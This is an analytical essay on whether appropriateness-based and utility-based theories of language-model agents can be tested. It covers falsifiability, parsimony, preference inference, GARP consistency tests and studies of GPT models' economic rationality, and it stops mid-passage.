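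A common behavior is not necessarily a norm. Manufacturers cut nuts to fit existing bolts, which is a convention, but it would continue even if nobody disapproved of those who broke it. Conversely, people praise skilled woodworking, which makes it normative, but woodworkers cut good joints mainly because bad ones fall apart.

Researchers can observe sanctions without observing the behavior itself. Leibo and colleagues describe a study by Mathew and Boyd among the Turkana, herders in northwest Kenya who organize cattle raids without a central authority. The researchers told people stories about a warrior who had contributed little to a raid and asked whether they would criticize him, refuse to lend him an animal or refuse to let their daughter marry him. People endorsed these sanctions significantly more often when the warrior was a coward than when he was merely unskilled. The study measured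 disapproval of cowardice without counting deserters, so a later count could contradict a prediction based on that disapproval.

In the running example, a researcher could show bystanders games between friends and record whether they condemn defectors or praise cooperators. If they do neither, then cooperating with friends isn't normative in this sense, however often agents do it. A theorist who had claimed that agents cooperate because of a general norm would be wrong.

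He could still avoid refutation in several ways. He could say, for instance, that the bystanders did sanction the defectors but the researcher missed it, because what counts as a sanction is a matter of convention. When the anthropologist Jean Briggs lived with an Inuit group in northern Canada, she didn't understand repeated warnings about displaying emotion in public, and her hosts had to give stronger ones. The researcher can easily rule out this defense by asking members of the society beforehand how to read the reactions. People within a society usually agree on which reactions express disapproval, even when they disagree about who deserves it.

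The formal definition causes a deeper problem. In the 2026 version, Leibo and colleagues also define a sanction as socially caused information that reverses which of two actions is more likely. Suppose that bystanders condemn a defector and he defects again just as readily. By this definition their condemnation was not a sanction, so the claim that sanctions change behavior cannot be proved wrong. This is the same circularity as before, now in the definition of sanctions instead of norms. The plainer definition, in terms of approval and disapproval, avoids it as long as someone other than the defector decides what counts as disapproval.

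Finally, the definition of a norm requires only that *at least one* widespread convention favor an action. Another may favor the opposite, as when law and local custom conflict on the 65-mile-per-hour road. If bystanders admire both executives who bargain hard and those who deal fairly, then defecting and cooperating are both normative after the business prompt, even if the researcher has measured the sanctions perfectly. In the theory, the network determines which convention prevails. Influences other than general norms can also prevail, including physical pain and the private history of a particular friendship. An agent that breaks a well-established norm therefore contradicts the theory only if the theorist has said in advance that the norm would prevail.

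### Stability and newcomers

Leibo and colleagues offer two conjectures about groups. The first is that populations with established norms will tend to maintain them. Each sanction steers people toward the norm and adds to the precedent for sanctioning, so the pattern reinforces itself. It would count against this conjecture if a norm collapsed soon after researchers confirmed it, with nothing else changing.

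A theorist can avoid refutation by relying on the word "tend", or on another part of the theory. The theory sets out to explain five facts about norms, one of which is that some stay fixed for decades while others change rapidly. Its proponents mention mask-wearing, which spread very quickly in the COVID-19 pandemic. Since the theory has mechanisms for both persistence and sudden change, a theorist can use whichever one fits the data. To make a usable prediction, he has to say when each applies. One of the experiments the proponents cite, by Centola and colleagues, offers a starting point. In it, a committed minority brought the whole group over to its convention once it grew beyond a critical size of about 25 percent. A theorist could predict that a norm of cooperation among agents will survive 100 rounds with 10 percent dissenters and give way with 40 percent. The theory itself doesn't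 supply these numbers, but once he has chosen them, his prediction can be proved wrong.

The second conjecture is that actors who join a population will adopt its norms because they see or hear about others being sanctioned. To test this, a researcher could put a newcomer with no memories into a group of agents that cooperate with strangers and scold defectors, and give a second newcomer the same records of play with the scolding removed. If the first newcomer ended up no more cooperative than the second, that would be evidence against the proposed mechanism.

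Leibo and colleagues' conjecture assumes that the newcomer understands which actions are sanctions and has a pattern-completion network close enough to everyone else's. When a newcomer fails to conform, a defender can save the conjecture by denying that one of these assumptions held. This is harder to do with language-model agents than with people, because a researcher can run every agent on the same model, which makes the networks identical, and can check beforehand that the newcomer recognizes a scolding.

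### Distraction and argument

The theory distinguishes norms by where the actor stores them. *Explicit norms* are rules that people can state, such as laws and proverbs, and a recent one influences an actor only when the actor retrieves it from memory into the workspace. Repetition builds *implicit norms*, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, into the network. People agree on what breaks these norms but cannot put the rule into words.

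On this account, someone who must keep repeating a string of digits has less of the workspace free, so she should find it hard to carry out the several steps that a stated rule can require. She should still be able to follow an implicit norm, which needs only one quick completion. Leibo and colleagues cite an experiment by Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla in which a distracting task removed people's rationalizations of their moral judgments but left the judgments intact. This result fits the theory, but it also fits the view that the judgments come from a quick emotional reaction. It is also weaker support than it seems, because Leibo and colleagues set out to explain five facts, one of which was that norms work automatically and resist distraction.

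If people stopped following an implicit norm when distracted, that would contradict the theory, but a defender could reply that the norm must have been explicit all along. A researcher can prevent this by classifying the norm before the test. She asks members of the community to write down the rule, and if they agree on the cases but not on the wording, the norm is implicit by the theory's own definition. She then runs the distraction test and accepts the result.

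Leibo and colleagues make a bolder claim about argument. They say that repetition changes implicit norms but reflection doesn't, and that these norms are no more likely to move toward sound arguments than toward unsound ones. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt found people who still condemned eating one's own dead pet dog after an interviewer had answered each of their reasons and they had run out of new ones. It would count against the claim if a single good argument changed people's judgment permanently and a bad argument of equal length didn't.

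A defender could again say that the norm was explicit, or that the person was responding to an audience. Leibo and colleagues hold that implicit norms override explicit ones only in private. In public, people follow whichever norm is likely to bring them less disapproval, which is usually the explicit one if it is a law enforced by police. So someone who changes her behavior after hearing an argument may have wanted the approval of the person who made it. A researcher can rule out this explanation by letting participants answer anonymously and checking again a month later. But a new rule can become implicit if people practice it often enough, so the researcher should also make sure that participants haven't practiced it during that month.

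### Fixing the inputs first

The theory can still make definite predictions. Once someone has specified the network, the memories, the rule for retrieving them, the framing functions and the questions, the theory gives a probability for every action, which anyone with a computer can calculate. Changing the memory of Bob's request changes the prediction, but the new prediction is just as definite. Any choice can be called appropriate when someone picks these inputs after seeing what Alice ate.

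Some of the theory's definitions describe experiments. A convention, for example, should weaken if precedents change. Leibo and colleagues imagine editing someone's memories so that everyone who said "hello" said "duck duck duck" instead. An actor who follows convention should then greet people with "duck duck duck", and should be more likely to do so the larger the share of memories edited. Nobody can edit a person's memories this way, but a researcher can edit those of a language-model agent that keeps them in a text file. She could change a quarter, then half, then all of the records of players cooperating with friends into records of defection. If cooperation with friends is a convention, the agent should cooperate with friends less at each step.

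If it doesn't fall, the defender can reply that the convention has moved from the agent's memory into its network, where editing the file can't change it. This is a fair reply, since under the theory well-practiced conventions do move there. But it leads to a further prediction, that retraining the network on the altered records will succeed where editing the memory failed.

If the theorist predicts a language-model agent's choices by running the same model on the same prompt with the same memories, he is just running the agent twice. His prediction will come true, apart from random variation, but it would do so just as reliably if the agent were maximizing points. To test whether appropriateness affects the choice, he has to predict the effect of a change. For example, he could have the agent answer "What kind of situation is this?" before it plays, then replace its answer "a business rivalry"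 with "a favor between colleagues" and leave the rest of the prompt alone. If he predicted that cooperation would rise by at least 20 percentage points and it doesn't change, his account of that agent is wrong.

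## Whether simplicity can decide between two accounts that fit everything

When two theories fit the same evidence, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a rule of thumb called Occam's razor. Leibo and colleagues use it to argue for appropriateness over rational choice. But their argument works only if the two theories differ. If a utility or a norm may depend on anything, the two accounts are the same function under different names.

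### One function with two names

Let p(a|x) be the probability that an agent takes action a in context x, where x covers everything from the wording of the prompt to the agent's past. A utility theorist can define

u(a, x) = log p(a|x)

The softmax rule at a temperature of 1 then returns the original probabilities, as it does with the biased coin. The theorist leaves off the list any action the agent never takes.

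An appropriateness theorist doesn't need the logarithm. She calls p(a|x) the degree to which a is appropriate for this agent in x, and adds that the agent takes each action with a probability equal to its appropriateness. Her account returns p(a|x) too. Here are both accounts of the language model that usually defected after the business prompt and usually cooperated after the friends prompt:

| Prompt | Action | Appropriateness | Utility |
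|---|---|---|---|
| Business | Defect | 0.88 | −0.13 |
| Business | Cooperate | 0.12 | −2.12 |
| Friends | Defect | 0.12 | −2.12 |
| Friends | Cooperate | 0.88 | −0.13 |

Taking logarithms turns the third column into the fourth, and taking exponentials turns the fourth back into the third, so no choice the model makes could favor one over the other. Simplicity can't favor one either, because a program that computes the appropriateness of every action needs only one more line to compute the utilities, and vice versa.

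The two accounts make different predictions only when theorists limit what each account may depend on. If beliefs are held fixed, a utility function that depends only on points predicts equal defection after both prompts, but an appropriateness theorist whose panel rated the actions differently in the two frames would predict a difference.

Theorists can also absorb the rival account in words. A utility theorist can add a taste for following norms. If doing what friends expect is worth 3 extra points to the agent, cooperating with a friend is worth 6 and defecting 5 when the friend cooperates, and cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 1 when the friend defects. Researchers who use models with a norm weight make predictions from a bonus like this, but they measure the norm first. A theorist who picks the bonus after seeing the choice has only redescribed the choice, as taking a logarithm does.

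Leibo and colleagues, conversely, explain maximization in terms of appropriateness, as something people learn to do because their community approves of it. Journals reject economists' papers that violate the axioms of expected utility, and a manager who can't defend a decision with a cost-benefit analysis may suffer professionally. If the text in an agent's workspace includes the goal of maximizing quarterly profits, a network trained on business writing will continue it with actions that raise profits, without using a utility function.

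Both sides can also explain punishment. In many rational-choice theories, punishment changes the payoffs. If a friend's scolding takes 3 points from a defector, defecting earns 2 or −2, less than the 3 or 0 from cooperating. Leibo and colleagues treat scolding as information that changes what the network predicts, including for people who only hear about it. When someone remarks to a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, the prime minister never hears it, but the friend may vote differently. A utility theorist can answer that the friend has learned what others would condemn *him* for, so his expected payoffs have changed as well.

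### The argument from parsimony

The 2026 paper by Leibo and colleagues argues as follows:

1. The pattern-completion theory can reproduce everything that rational-choice theories explain.
2. When two theories explain the same data, only parsimony is left to decide between them.
3. Pattern completion needs one mechanism. Rational choice needs a maximizer and also a utility function for every context, which the modeler has to supply from outside.
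4. We should therefore prefer the pattern-completion theory.

Premise 1 allows that incentives work. Leibo and colleagues say that incentives have common and obvious effects, and that pattern completion explains these effects more simply. If agents defect more when the reward for defecting rises, an analyst can say that the network has absorbed many stories about people who respond to rewards, but if they defected less, she could cite stories about people who resent bribes. So if the analyst may choose the inputs freely, the theory can fit either result, which makes premise 1 true but also means that the theory predicts nothing.

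Leibo and colleagues could reply that the inputs are less free than this. They assume that adults who share a language and a culture have nearly the same network and differ mainly in their memories, and that a model trained on enough of the culture's text is a good stand-in for that network. These assumptions rule out some results. For example, Leibo and colleagues expect a model trained only on text from 1950 to have different norms about gender and authority from one trained on text from 2025. A researcher could train the 1950 model without that year's opinion surveys, then compare its judgments with them. If its judgments matched today's surveys better, that would be evidence against the assumptions.

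But premise 1 then needs evidence, because a network fixed in this way may not reproduce some results that rational choice explains. The paper supports the premise with illustrations such as the quarterly-profits prompt, but does not run a fixed network on the experiments that economists have explained. I expect such a network would reproduce many of their results, since people write so much about incentives, but someone needs to test this.

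**Premise 2** leaves out predicting new data. In the running example, the researcher can present the game as a contest between rival teams. A utility theorist who says that the agent gives a rival's points no weight predicts defection. An appropriateness theorist whose panel rated cooperation as good sportsmanship predicts cooperation. One prediction will be wrong, however simple the theory behind it. Simplicity often helps identify the better predictor, because a theory with many adjustable parts can fit chance patterns in the old data, but in that case it matters only as a guide to prediction.

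Leibo and colleagues might reply that a theory able to explain everything its rival explains will also explain the new result, so the two remain tied. That is true of the unrestricted theories, which predict nothing about the rival teams. They also claim that their theory explains things that rational choice does not, such as taboos on harmless foods and people's liking for whatever is familiar. If they are right, the two theories don't explain the same data, and parsimony isn't the only criterion left. If a utility theorist adds a taste for keeping taboos, the theories are tied again, but only because he has used the freedom that lets an unrestricted theory fit any result.

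Whether **Premise 3** is true depends on what we count. The utility function "own points plus w times the other player's" has one adjustable number and applies to every two-player game with points. The pattern-completion theory needs a network with many weights, plus memories and prompts. If a maximizer and its utility function count as two assumptions, then a pattern completer and its contents also count as two.

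Their best reply is that training, not the analyst, sets the weights, and that the same network is used for every situation. This is fair, because a part that nobody can adjust doesn't help anyone fit the data. They also object that small changes in the order of the payoffs can transform a rational-choice result, and that modelers have little guidance for reducing a complicated situation to a few numbers. But the analyst writes the memories and the prompts, and small changes there matter too. For example, swapping the labels A and B changed some of GPT-4o's decisions.

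A fairer count would let both sides use the same trained network for general knowledge, since an economist also has to know what friends and executives are. Each side would then write down whatever else it needed to predict a particular agent's choices, which might be a weight or two for the economist and a page of memories for the appropriateness theorist. If both predicted new choices equally well, the shorter list would deserve some preference. The account this favors might differ between a game with stated points and a wedding.

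### Tastes that change

Leibo and colleagues also object that *revealed preference*, in which economists infer preferences from choices, and inverse reinforcement learning both assume that the agent's utility function stays the same over time. If someone chooses rock music in one period and electronic music in a later one, no fixed ranking of the two fits both choices, although the obvious explanation is that she changed her mind. In the pattern-completion theory, a preference is whatever the network infers from her current memories and situation, so it changes when they do.

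The utility-based approach does assume a fixed ranking of preferences, but that assumption also makes it refutable. If an economist assumes that a listener will always prefer rock to electronic music, he is proved wrong when she switches. If he allows her taste to change at any time and for any reason, he can fit whatever she plays each day but can't predict what she will play the next. An appropriateness-based explanation has the same problem if the analyst waits to see what she plays before choosing which of her memories explain it.

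People's tastes change, so a theory on which they never change is false over a lifetime. The economist can instead assume that tastes hold still for the hour an experiment lasts, or state how they change, for example by supposing that every hour of listening to a genre adds a fixed amount to its utility. With that rule, he would predict that people who have just heard 20 hours of electronic music will choose it more often than people who haven't. Leibo and colleagues could derive a similar prediction by adding 20 hours of listening to a simulated person's memories.

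More broadly, they criticize economists for not explaining where tastes come from. Many economic models do have this gap. The pattern-completion theory fills it if its proponents can predict agents' tastes from their histories alone.

### Goals and mistakes

Simplicity also fails at a task within utility theory. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who wants to learn what a person values from what she does, without assuming that she is rational. They split the person into a reward function R and a *planner* P, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill, biases and errors. Her behavior is then

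π = P(R)

and the observer, who sees only π, has to work out both P and R.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that any reward function fits any policy. The observer just has to choose a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π. Three pairs that fit every policy are especially simple:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π takes, 0 for others |
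| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π takes, 0 for others |

The reward in the middle row is the one Shah gave the twitching robot. We learn nothing about the person from any of the three pairs, but simplicity gives the observer little reason to reject them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Applying the planner to the reward in the simplest pair that fits the behavior gives π, and a few more instructions turn π into any of the three pairs in the table. The shortest program for each of them is therefore at most slightly longer than the one for the simplest pair.

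Simplicity also gives little reason to prefer a planner P and reward R over the same pair with both signs reversed. Let −P be the planner that does with any reward what P does with its negative. Then −P(−R) = P(R), so a person who wants points and is good at getting them behaves exactly like a person who hates points and always does the opposite of what would satisfy her. The two descriptions are about equally long because they differ by only two minus signs. Watching her for longer wouldn't help, since the proof holds even if the observer knows her whole policy.

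These results hold only for programming languages that can express such operations briefly. A language could be designed to give the true pair a one-character name and make the descriptions of all the others very long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claims to languages they consider reasonable.

They also conjecture that the sensible description of a human being is much longer than the pairs in the table. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's biases would have to give the size of this effect for every product, and it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The sensible description is therefore long, but it may not be longer than the alternatives, because a policy that includes all these quirks is long too. The shortest program for the policy might even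 compute it from the person's goals and biases. The razor would then slightly favor the sensible pair over the three in the table, but it would still not exclude the person who hates points, because that result doesn't depend on the conjecture.

An appropriateness theorist faces the same ambiguity if she separates an agent's norm from its reading of the situation. An agent that cooperates with friends and defects against business partners may follow the norm "share with friends and compete in business" and recognize each situation correctly. Or it may instead follow the opposite norm and mistake friends for business partners and vice versa. Both descriptions fit every choice and are about equally long.

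Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, premises about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply them. The softmax rule provides one, that people choose better options more often than worse ones. This excludes the person who always does the opposite of what she wants. But the rule treats mistakes as random, so if someone makes the same mistake every time, a program that relies on it will count the result as her preference.

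In the running example, the agent might cooperate with a friend because it values the friend's points or because it misread the payoffs. The researcher can ask it to state the payoffs before it chooses. If it states them correctly, misreading becomes a poor explanation, provided she assumes the answer reflects the information the agent uses when it plays.

### Judging a framework by its models

A defender of either account can say that this criticism is misplaced because nobody should expect a framework to make predictions by itself. Leibo and colleagues argued this way in 2024, claiming only that their computational model is useful, not that it describes how people really are. On this view, parsimony makes modeling more convenient but gives no reason to think that people lack utility functions.

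Some utility theorists are equally modest. In *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, Ross and Wang (2025) treat a utility function as a model of a person's choices, not as the cause of those choices. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we attribute beliefs and preferences to ourselves and others to make sense of behavior and coordinate with one another. They add that nobody can identify what a person believes or prefers independently of social expectations. If they are right, there may be no further fact about whether a utility or a norm caused the agent's behavior, and we should ask which framework produces better models.

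This is a reasonable defense as long as its users count the failures too. A framework that yields one successful model after 50 failed ones has not done well, and results that modelers put in by hand should not count in a model's favor. Ross and Wang's subject shows how easily that can happen. They compare two influential accounts of how norms change, by the economist Timur Kuran and the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri.

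Kuran studied sudden reversals such as the collapse of support for the communist governments of Eastern Europe in the late 1980s. He explained them by *preference falsification*, in which people publicly support a norm that they privately dislike. In his model, a person who speaks up gains *expressive utility*, the satisfaction of being sincere, but may lose *reputational utility*, which depends on how others respond. A few people who care unusually strongly about sincerity speak first. As others join them, the reputational loss from speaking honestly shrinks, until at a tipping point most people gain by abandoning the norm.

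Bicchieri holds that people follow social norms provided they expect others to follow them and to approve. These expectations can be wrong. Psychologists first used the term *pluralistic ignorance* for cases in which people misjudge what is normal. American college students, for example, overestimate how much their peers drink and may drink more as a result. Ross and Wang point out that such norms usually change slowly, as better information spreads, and that later writers have blurred the difference between this case and Kuran's.

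The difference matters because Kuran infers hidden preferences from the speed of the change. If that speed is our only evidence of hidden preferences, we can't also use them to explain it. Ross and Wang want a unified model that produces sudden change in some conditions and gradual change in others, without the modeler choosing between them after the fact. They outline what such a model would need but don't build it.

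One of those ingredients could supply the missing evidence. According to Ross and Wang, people who falsify their preferences express contradictory preferences in different groups, such as a closed online forum and a public meeting. The students who drink too much usually have no settled view, in any group, about whether everyone should. A researcher could record what people say in both settings before anything changes. If their statements contradict each other, she would predict a sudden collapse after a public signal such as an election result. If people merely misjudge what others do, she would predict a slow decline after they see accurate figures. The proposed distinction would be wrong if the first change were slow and the second sudden.

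She would have to collect the statements carefully, because Ross and Wang expect people who falsify their preferences to do so with an interviewer too, unless they think the interviewer belongs to their own minority.

Ross and Wang are less convincing when they criticize Bicchieri's category of moral norms, which people follow regardless of what they expect of others. They doubt that such norms are common enough to matter, and argue that someone who announced a moral rule that nobody else accepted, such as a ban on signing documents in green ink, would seem not to understand morality. But people can share a norm and still follow it unconditionally. Many people object to eating meat, and a vegetarian might keep refusing it even if everyone else dropped the objection. A researcher could test this by changing what the vegetarian expects others to do and approve of, and seeing whether she still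 refuses meat.

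## Consistency tests and how much behavior they rule out

Economists can test whether an agent maximizes a utility function without guessing which one. They require only that utility depend on the amounts the agent chooses and that more of anything be better. These requirements exclude Shah's table of 1s and 0s, which depends on the agent's history, and a utility of zero for everything, under which more is not better. They still allow tastes from near-complete selfishness to near-complete generosity, but some choices contradict every utility function that meets both requirements.

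Suppose a language-model agent has 10 tokens to spend on points for itself and points for another player. It can buy fractions of a point. The prices change between two rounds:

| Round | Price of an own point | Price of the other's point | Agent buys | Cost of the other round's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 own, 4 for the other | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 own, 2 for the other | 8 |

In round 1 the agent could have bought (4, 2), the bundle it chose in round 2, for 8 tokens and spent the other 2 on extra points for both players, ending with (5, 2.5). It chose (2, 4) instead, so it must like (2, 4) at least as much as (5, 2.5). If more points are better, it must then like (2, 4) more than (4, 2). But in round 2 it turned down (2.5, 5) for (4, 2), so by the same reasoning it must like (4, 2) more than (2, 4). No utility function that increases with both amounts fits both choices.

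### Afriat's theorem

The general rule is the *Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference*, or GARP. A chosen bundle is *directly revealed preferred* to every bundle the agent could have afforded at the time. It is *revealed preferred* to another bundle if a chain of such comparisons connects them. GARP requires that if x is revealed preferred to y, the agent never chooses y when x costs strictly less than what it spends. Write pₜ for the prices in round t, xₜ for the bundle chosen and pₜ·xₜ for its cost. Then if xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ, GARP requires

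pₛ·xₜ ≥ pₛ·xₛ

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that this condition is exactly what utility maximization implies for a finite set of budgets. The choices satisfy GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function ranks each chosen bundle at least as high as everything else the agent could afford. (Concave means roughly that extra points add less and less utility.) The theorem also turns the search for a utility function into arithmetic. The analyst looks for a utility level uₜ for each choice and a positive number λₜ, the value of an extra token in that round, such that for every pair of rounds

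uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ)

In the example, each round's rejected bundle cost 2 tokens less than the chosen one, so the inequalities are u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive. When suitable numbers exist, the analyst can build a utility function by giving each bundle x the smallest value of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ) across the rounds.

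Because the theorem works in both directions, GARP captures all the testable implications of this version of utility theory. Andrews (2026) concludes in *Revealed Rationality* that if a model passes, no further test of the same choices can reject it as irrational. The theorem also shows that choices from ordinary budgets cannot contradict the claim that extra points matter less and less, because if any utility function under which the agent could always do slightly better fits the choices, a concave one fits them too.

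### Scoring near misses

According to *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), data with many choices per person almost always contain some violations of GARP, so researchers also measure how serious the violations are. The usual measure is Afriat's *critical cost efficiency index*. For a number e between 0 and 1, the analyst counts a bundle as rejected only if it cost no more than e times what the agent spent. The index is the largest e at which the violations disappear. In the example, each rejected bundle cost 8 of the 10 tokens, so the index is 0.8. The agent behaves like a utility maximizer who may waste up to 20 percent of its budget.

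The index can miss a violation when two costs are exactly equal. Suppose the agent again buys (2, 4) in round 1 but buys 3⅓ points for each player in round 2. That second bundle would have cost exactly 10 tokens in round 1, so the agent revealed a weak preference for (2, 4). In round 2 it rejected (2, 4) when that bundle cost only 8 tokens, so the two choices together violate GARP. But lowering e even slightly below 1 removes the round 1 comparison, so the index is 1, the score for perfect consistency. Andrews shows that drawing prices at random from a continuous range avoids such ties if the agent spends its whole budget and doesn't let earlier rounds affect its choice.

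A *money pump index*, which measures how much a trader could extract from the agent, does not have this flaw. In the original example, a trader could buy each bundle in the round where it costs 8 and sell it to the agent in the round where the agent pays 10, making 4 tokens on sales of 20. But Andrews notes that these indices can jump when the agent's choices change only slightly, which makes them awkward for training a model.

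### How often a random chooser passes

Passing a consistency test shows little if almost any agent would pass. Suppose an agent in the two-round example picks a point on each budget line uniformly at random. In round 1 it can buy between 0 and 10 points for itself. Its round 1 bundle is cheaper in round 2 only if it buys fewer than 3⅓, which happens a third of the time. By symmetry, its round 2 bundle is cheaper in round 1 a third of the time. The agent violates GARP when both happen, so it fails 1 time in 9 and passes 89 percent of the time.

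The economist Stephen Bronars proposed in 1987 that researchers report this failure rate among random choosers as the power of the test. Here the power is only 11 percent. Random choosers average 0.98 on the efficiency index in this design, and even an agent that always spends every token on the more expensive points, the most inconsistent pattern possible, scores 0.5. An efficiency score therefore means little without the scores of random choosers facing the same budgets. Accepting any score of 0.8 or more weakens the test further, because only 4 percent of random choosers then fail.

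More rounds make the test harder to pass if the budgets cross. When random choosers face each of the two budgets ten times, about 97 percent of them violate GARP. But if prices stay the same and only the number of tokens changes, nobody can fail, because one budget always contains the other. So even decades of data on households that get richer at constant prices would not test utility maximization.

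Reinhard Selten, who shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics for his work on game theory, combined a theory's success with its permissiveness in a single number:

Selten's index = share of observed behavior that fits − share of possible behavior that the theory allows

A theory that allows everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, and so does one that rules out everything. If choices are random, the two shares are equal on average, so the index is also about zero. If an agent passes the two-round test, utility theory scores 1 − 0.89 = 0.11.

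The theorist can score higher by claiming more. Suppose she says the agent cares equally about both players, so (2, 4) and (4, 2) have the same utility. The agent should then never buy fewer points for the player whose points are cheaper, because swapping the two amounts would be just as good and leave tokens over. A random chooser follows this rule in both rounds only 4 times in 9. A perfect pass now scores 0.56, five times as much as before, though the theory is also more likely to fail. Economists use the same approach with risky choices. One stricter version of the efficiency index in *Ever since Ellsberg* measures how far budgets must shrink before the choices fit expected utility, rather than just some increasing utility function.

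### The same measures for a norm theory

These measures can be applied without utility, because they require only a list of possible behaviors and a theory that specifies which ones are allowed. Suppose a panel rates two actions in each of ten scenarios, and an appropriateness theorist predicts that the agent will always take the higher-rated one. The theory allows only one of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible records of ten choices. If the agent produces that record, Selten's index is 0.999.

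Few agents do the appropriate thing no matter how much they lose by it, so the theorist may prefer to add a norm weight w, the most points the agent will give up to act appropriately. Suppose the appropriate action means giving up 1 point in the first scenario, 2 in the second and so on up to 10. If the theorist can choose w after seeing the choices, the theory allows 11 records, from never taking the appropriate action to always taking it. If she has also left open whose ratings count, the amount of freedom depends on whether she must choose one community for the whole experiment or can choose again for each scenario.

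| What the theorist may choose afterward | Records allowed | Index for a perfect fit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.999 |
| One of two communities that always disagree | 2 | 0.998 |
| One norm weight for all ten scenarios | 11 | 0.989 |
| A new community or norm weight for each scenario | 1,024 | 0 |

One adjustable number makes little difference by this measure, but a theory with ten no longer rules out any behavior. The theorist can keep norm weights and communities, but she has to hold them fixed across scenarios to avoid this.

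Selten's index counts only exact fits, but a theory can rule out nearly every record while still coming close to most of them. The economists Drew Fudenberg, Wayne Gao and Annie Liang developed a measure of *restrictiveness* that takes near misses into account. The analyst generates random behavior, fits the theory to it as closely as she can, and records the remaining error. She repeats this many times and divides the average error by the average error of a simple baseline with no adjustable parameters. A theory that fits everything scores 0, and one that fits random behavior no better than the baseline scores 1. She may exclude absurd behavior from the random sample so that a theory gets no credit for ruling out, say, a preference for less money.

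In the ten scenarios, a baseline that always predicts the appropriate action gets 5 of 10 coin flips wrong on average. The theory with one norm weight, fitted to each set of coin flips, gets about 2.9 wrong, so its restrictiveness is 2.9/5, or 0.58. A theory that cannot exactly fit 99 percent of possible records can therefore still match about 7 of 10 random choices on average. If a fitted norm weight explains 70 percent of an agent's choices, it fits them no better than it would fit coin flips.

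A restrictive theory can still be false, so Fudenberg and his colleagues pair the measure with a second one, which compares how well the theory and the baseline predict real behavior.

### GPT-3.5 and human consumers

The first GARP test of a language model used GPT-3.5, so it is now mainly of historical interest. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the model 100 points to divide between two goods at varying prices, 25 times in a row. Depending on the version, the goods were two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for itself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. They ran each version 100 times. They also gave the same kinds of tasks to 347 people, split between this design and two variations.

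| Domain | GPT runs with no violation | GPT's average index | People's average index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 95 of 100 | 0.998 | 0.980 |
| Time | 89 of 100 | 0.997 | 0.985 |
| Self and other | 81 of 100 | 0.997 | 0.967 |
| Food | 92 of 100 | 0.999 | 0.963 |

Chen and colleagues checked the test's power with Bronars's method and found that 99.9 percent of simulated random choosers violated GARP. Selten's index is therefore about 0.95 for choices about risk and 0.81 for choices between self and other, far above the 0.11 from two rounds. The scores fell when the researchers presented the same prices in a less familiar way.

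An agent can score better than random choosers on GARP without considering prices, though. One that always puts half its points on each good satisfies GARP perfectly, as does one that puts everything on the first good or keeps to any other fixed split. Any fixed split maximizes a Cobb-Douglas utility function, so testing the agent on more budgets would never produce a violation. Chen and colleagues also checked whether GPT bought less of a good when its relative price rose. But an agent that always splits its points evenly passes that check too, because the same number of points buys fewer units when the price is higher.

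The estimates of GPT's preferences are better evidence that it responded to prices. The fitted utility function for self and other implies that when the other person's money is half as expensive as its own, GPT spends about two thirds of its points on the other person, rather than the half that a fixed even split would give. In the same estimates, GPT weights the two people almost equally, while the human subjects weight themselves considerably more. The fitted function makes predictions about choices at new prices that could turn out to be wrong, whereas passing GARP only shows that some utility function fits the choices already observed.

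Andrews accepts that the test had enough power for its purpose, but notes that it used only two goods and relatively few budgets. With two goods, any inconsistent cycle of choices includes two choices that directly contradict each other. With three goods, an agent can reveal a preference for bundle A over B, B over C and C over A even when no two of the choices conflict. A test with more goods can catch these longer cycles. Andrews also notes that a researcher can collect far more choices from a language model than from a person.

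People do much worse on a harder test. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) analyzed an earlier experiment in which 154 people each divided a budget among three goods 50 times. Only 20 of them satisfied GARP throughout, and the average efficiency index was 0.870. If random choosers almost never pass such a test, which seems likely, Selten's index is about 0.13. Utility theory scores slightly higher here, even though 87 percent of people violate it, than in the two-round example, where a single agent would obey it perfectly. The theory is still false as an exact description of most of these people.

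Assuming that people satisfy GARP may still help to predict their choices. Aguiar and Kashaev took Chronos-2, a forecasting model from Amazon, and trained it further on 40,000 simulated consumers who satisfied GARP. They then gave it each real person's first 35 choices and had it predict the later ones. Its errors were 31 percent smaller than those of the original model for the next choice and 17 to 18 percent smaller over longer horizons. This was a risky prediction, because training on consumers more consistent than real people could have made the forecasts worse.

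Part of the gain could have come from the budget rather than consistency, since the simulated consumers, like the real ones, spent exactly 100 at every set of prices. Training a model on random choosers who also spend exactly 100 would show how much of the gain came from the budget alone.

Aguiar and Kashaev also cite research showing that the efficiency index is highly sensitive to how an experiment measures choices, which is a reason to be cautious about ranking GPT-3.5 above people based on small differences in the index.

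### Larger models and fitted utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested consistency without budgets. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 percent fall in global poverty, and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred. They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers. Then they fitted a model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), so that

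P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

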